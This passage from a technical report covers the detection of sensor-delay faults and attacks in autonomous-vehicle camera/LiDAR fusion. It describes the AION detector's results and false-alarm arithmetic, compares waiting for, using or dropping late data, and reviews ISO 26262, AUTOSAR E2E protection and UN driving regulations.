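When both sensors were attacked, the AUC for constant delay was 0.97 on KITTI and 0.99 on nuScenes. For random delay, it was 0.92 and 0.88, because random shifts sometimes leave the frames briefly aligned. The training and test data came from the same recordings, with the first half used for training, and Shahriar and colleagues warn that such detectors may do worse in unfamiliar surroundings.

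The same group's next detector, AION, replaces the classifier with a search for the best alignment over time. Shahriar, Al Barat and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Temporal Misalignment Attacks in Multimodal Fusion for Autonomous Driving*, describe how it works:

1. During training, the network learns to give matching images and scans similar lists of numbers, and mismatched ones different lists.
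2. The penalty for similarity between mismatched frames grows with the time between them.
3. While the car drives, AION fills a three-by-three table with the similarities between recent images and scans.
4. An algorithm called dynamic time warping finds the path from the first corner of the table to the last with the highest total similarity. A low total means a high alarm score.

The weight in the second step, for frames *i* and *j*, is:

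weight = tanh(|*i* − *j*| / τ)

Here τ is a setting, not a delay. When τ is 3, frames one step apart get a weight of 0.32 and frames ten steps apart get almost 1. Because neighbouring frames look alike, this weighting means the network can learn a gradual change instead of treating every mismatch as equally wrong.

In an idealised table, frames from the same moment have a similarity of 1 and all others have 0. If the sensors are aligned, the best path follows the diagonal and totals 3. If the images are one step late, the 1s lie beside the diagonal and the best path totals only 2.

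AION was tested on recorded drives in which ten of every 25 frames were disturbed. The table gives the nuScenes results. The last two columns show the share of faulty windows AION detected at a threshold that kept false alarms below 1%.

| Fault | AUC, LiDAR only | AUC, both sensors | Caught, LiDAR only | Caught, both sensors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen frame | 0.98 | 0.10 | 49% | 0.3% |
| Short freezes with gaps | 0.95 | 0.94 | 33% | 33% |
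| Slowly growing delay | 0.95 | 0.94 | 37% | 42% |
| Irregular delay | 0.93 | 0.91 | 29% | 29% |
| Random old frames | 0.96 | 0.94 | 35% | 37% |
| Reversed order | 0.96 | 0.51 | 35% | 0.9% |
| Delay from processor scheduling | 0.95 | 0.94 | 37% | 36% |

Across both datasets, AUC averaged 0.95 when faults affected only the camera or only the LiDAR. The published average for faults in both sensors is 0.92, but it excludes frozen frames and reversed order. Including those cases lowers the average to 0.75.

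An AUC of 0.10 is far worse than guessing and means that AION usually rated a freeze of both sensors as more normal than ordinary driving. This is probably because its path can also step sideways and adds up every cell it crosses. When both sensors freeze together, all nine similarities are close to 1, so a path through five cells totals about 5 instead of 3.

The older classifier may handle this case better, because nine equally high scores are unusual. But a car waiting in an empty street produces the same pattern. Camera and LiDAR data alone are not enough to tell the two apart, so Shahriar and colleagues propose adding inertial sensors and other vehicle signals.

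AION takes 3.26 milliseconds per check on an RTX 2080 Ti, a 2018 graphics card. That is 3 to 7% of the time between frames at 10 to 20 frames a second, and the check can run alongside object detection. This time excludes extracting features from the images and scans, which the car's detector has to do anyway.

In the same study, AION did better than a check for irregular spacing between timestamps, whose AUC was often below 0.8 on KITTI and below 0.7 on nuScenes. That check is a weak baseline because a steady delay leaves the spacing regular. The study did not compare AION with age limits, counters or missing-message timers, so AION's advantage might be smaller in a car that already has a good set of simple checks.

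### False alarms at ten frames a second

A system that checks ten frames a second makes 36,000 checks an hour, so a false-alarm rate of 1% produces 360 false alarms an hour, or one every ten seconds. To get down to one an hour, the rate would have to be about 0.003%.

Suppose a one-second delay occurs once in ten hours of driving. A detector that catches 35% of faulty windows would raise three or four true alarms during that second and 3,600 false ones over the ten hours, so only about one alarm in a thousand would be real.

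If successive checks were independent, requiring three alarms in a row would cut false alarms to about one every 28 hours, but it would catch the one-second delay only about 23% of the time. Successive checks share frames, however, so both false and true alarms tend to cluster, and the actual figures could differ a lot. An alarm from a content detector alone is therefore a poor reason to brake hard. It is more useful for triggering a mild response, or as supporting evidence when another check has also failed.

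### Waiting, using the frame or dropping the sensor

If one sensor is late, the software can wait for it, but the other sensors' data age in the meantime. Fan and colleagues note that skipping a detection cycle delays every later stage and becomes impractical if the sensor stays late for long.

They recommend choosing between the other two options based on the length of the delay. If the delay is below a limit, such as 150 milliseconds, a detector trained on late data should use the frame. If the delay is longer, the software should drop that sensor's input. At Zoox's ten frames a second, the software would use an image that is one frame late and discard one that is two frames late.

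When camera images arrive late, using them gives similar results to running without them. The table compares a detector that was trained on late data and used images 100 milliseconds late with a detector that was not trained on late data and ran without images.

| Object | Recall with late image | Recall without camera | Precision with late image | Precision without camera |
|---|---|---|---|---|
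| Cars | 73.7% | 69.6% | 40.3% | 42.6% |
| Cyclists and motorcyclists | 51.3% | 48.1% | 23.3% | 22.7% |
| Pedestrians | 34.4% | 37.5% | 22.0% | 25.2% |

With the late image, the detector found more cars and cyclists but fewer pedestrians than without it. A detector can work this well without a sensor only if it has been trained with sensor data missing. During training, Fan and colleagues randomly switched off the features from the camera, LiDAR or radar, with a 20% chance of losing one of them.

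Discarding the LiDAR hurts detection much more, because it supplies most of the information about distance. In the AsyncBEV tests described earlier, the CMT detector scored 70.0 with corrected LiDAR scans that were half a second late, but only 44.7 with cameras alone. A 150-millisecond limit would have discarded those scans, so the limit should depend on the sensor and on how well the detector can correct late data.

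The 150-millisecond figure is a suggestion, since Fan and colleagues published results for only one length of delay. They also define staleness relative to the other sensors, so the car needs a separate limit on the data's age.

### Limits that are too strict

A strict age limit can itself cause needless braking. If the software measures age from the first laser point of a 100-millisecond sweep, a limit of 100 milliseconds rejects every scan.

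Even with a generous limit, rare long delays can make a car brake unnecessarily. With the delays from the simulated Autoware drives described earlier, a car that braked whenever a result took more than 516 milliseconds would brake about once every ten seconds, although nothing had failed.

Rejecting frames can also lead to braking indirectly. In the lane-change simulation described earlier, dropped scans made Autoware's tracker lose other vehicles, and the car then stopped and never changed lanes.

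Developers can avoid much of this by setting the age limit above the normal range and basing the response on how long the fault lasts. After one late frame, the tracker can use its predictions for another 100 milliseconds. After half a second of late frames, those predictions may be off by a metre, so slowing down is justified.

### Slowing down and stopping

Shahriar and colleagues propose giving each sensor a confidence score and having the vehicle slow down, keep a larger distance or reduce its level of automation when confidence is low. They did not test these responses.

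A small reduction in speed can make up for a considerable delay. In the earlier stopping-distance example, a car travelling at 30 metres per second that detects a stationary obstacle at 100 metres must respond within 0.83 seconds to stop in time. If its data arrive another 200 milliseconds late, it can still stop in time if it slows to about 29 metres per second. For an extra 500 milliseconds, it has to slow to about 27.5 metres per second, which is a reduction from 108 to 99 km/h. This works for obstacles that the car can see from far away, but not for hidden ones such as the truck behind the parked van.

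Stopping is also risky, because a car that brakes in a traffic lane can be hit from behind, and one that pulls over needs a current view of the lane it crosses. If only the LiDAR is late, cameras and radar can still guide the stop. If an overloaded computer delays everything, the car needs a fallback that does not depend on that computer, such as a separate controller that stores a short stopping path. That path is safe only while the road ahead stays clear, so the main computer has to update it continually while its data are good.

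### Engineering standards

Under ISO 26262, the international standard for safety-related faults in vehicle electronics, designers must consider late communication. AUTOSAR, an industry partnership that standardises vehicle software, cites the standard's annex on communication when it lists repeated, lost and delayed information as faults that a system should detect in time.

AUTOSAR's *E2E Protocol Specification* (2024) includes a counter, a checksum, a data identifier and a timeout for this purpose. In this end-to-end (E2E) scheme, the sender adds the protective information and the receiver checks it, so the protection doesn't rely on the network between them. The 2022 edition, whose definitions appear in Qiita's *E2E Protocol Specification, AUTOSAR 22-11, FO, No.849* (2022), describes a delay as a message that arrives later than expected.

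That definition doesn't cover the age of the message's contents. If every scan waits 200 milliseconds inside the LiDAR before the sender adds the counter and checksum, the messages still arrive in order and at regular intervals. To detect this delay, the receiver would also need a trustworthy capture time in the protected message.

ISO 26262 covers hazards caused by malfunctions, while ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when a system works as designed but the design is inadequate for the situation. A faulty network switch that delays scans falls under ISO 26262. A detector that slows down in dense traffic, as Autoware's did in simulation, fits ISO 21448 better because no component has failed. A safety analysis limited to component failures could miss this kind of delay.

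### UN rules on automated driving

*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) covers systems that keep a car in its lane at up to 130 km/h without driver input. Such a system must check itself continuously for failures and confirm its detection range. The regulation's definition of a failure includes the loss of a single sensor or of data needed to calculate the car's path. These provisions do not mention late data, so whether the self-check would detect a late scan timestamped on arrival rather than at capture depends on the manufacturer's design.

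The regulation also ties the system's maximum speed to current sensor conditions, which gives designers a basis for slowing the car when data are late. If a severe failure occurs, or the driver ignores a request to take over, the car must perform a "minimum risk manoeuvre", which might mean stopping on the hard shoulder or in its own lane. A single sensor failure counts as severe only if something else also affects safe operation.

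Under one provision, if the system detects no vehicle behind it in the lane it is about to enter, it must assume that one is at the edge of its detection range, approaching at up to 160 km/h. A designer could treat an area last captured in a stale frame the same way.

The rule for vehicles that cut in limits delay indirectly. The car must avoid a collision if the time to collision, when the other vehicle is 30 centimetres into the lane, is greater than:

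closing speed / (2 × 6) + 0.35 seconds

At a closing speed of 10 metres per second, this is 1.18 seconds. The first term is the allowance for braking at 6 metres per second squared, as in the earlier stopping formula, and the other 0.35 seconds is the response time. The other vehicle's sideways movement must also have been visible for at least 0.72 seconds beforehand, so the car has at least 1.07 seconds in total to respond. If the car reacts only once the vehicle enters the lane, a 200-millisecond delay takes up more than half of the 0.35 seconds.

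In June 2026, the UN's vehicle-standards forum approved the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving (UN News, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026). One of them, UN Regulation No. 185, is not yet in force. The UN sent it to the participating countries on 30 July, and it takes effect after six months unless more than a fifth of them object (United Nations, 2026).

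According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft a new United Nations* (2026), the new rules rely less on fixed tests than on the manufacturer's safety management, monitoring of vehicles in use, and a safety case (a documented argument that the vehicle is safe). The draft of the companion global technical regulation set no quantitative performance requirements, according to Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), so it set no maximum age for sensor data.

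Manufacturers will have to justify their own limits instead. Under a June proposal summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), they would describe how the system responds to failures, for example with redundant equipment, a fallback or the removal of automated functions, and document the limitations of their simulation tools. Those limitations matter for late data because a simulator that delivers every frame on time cannot show how the car handles a delay. Guidance for manufacturers and authorities, dated 13 November 2026, covers performance in failure situations and the evidence they should provide (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026). Under this approach, an assessor can ask for a test in which scans arrive 200 milliseconds late with fresh timestamps, but the draft sets no numerical limit for passing it.
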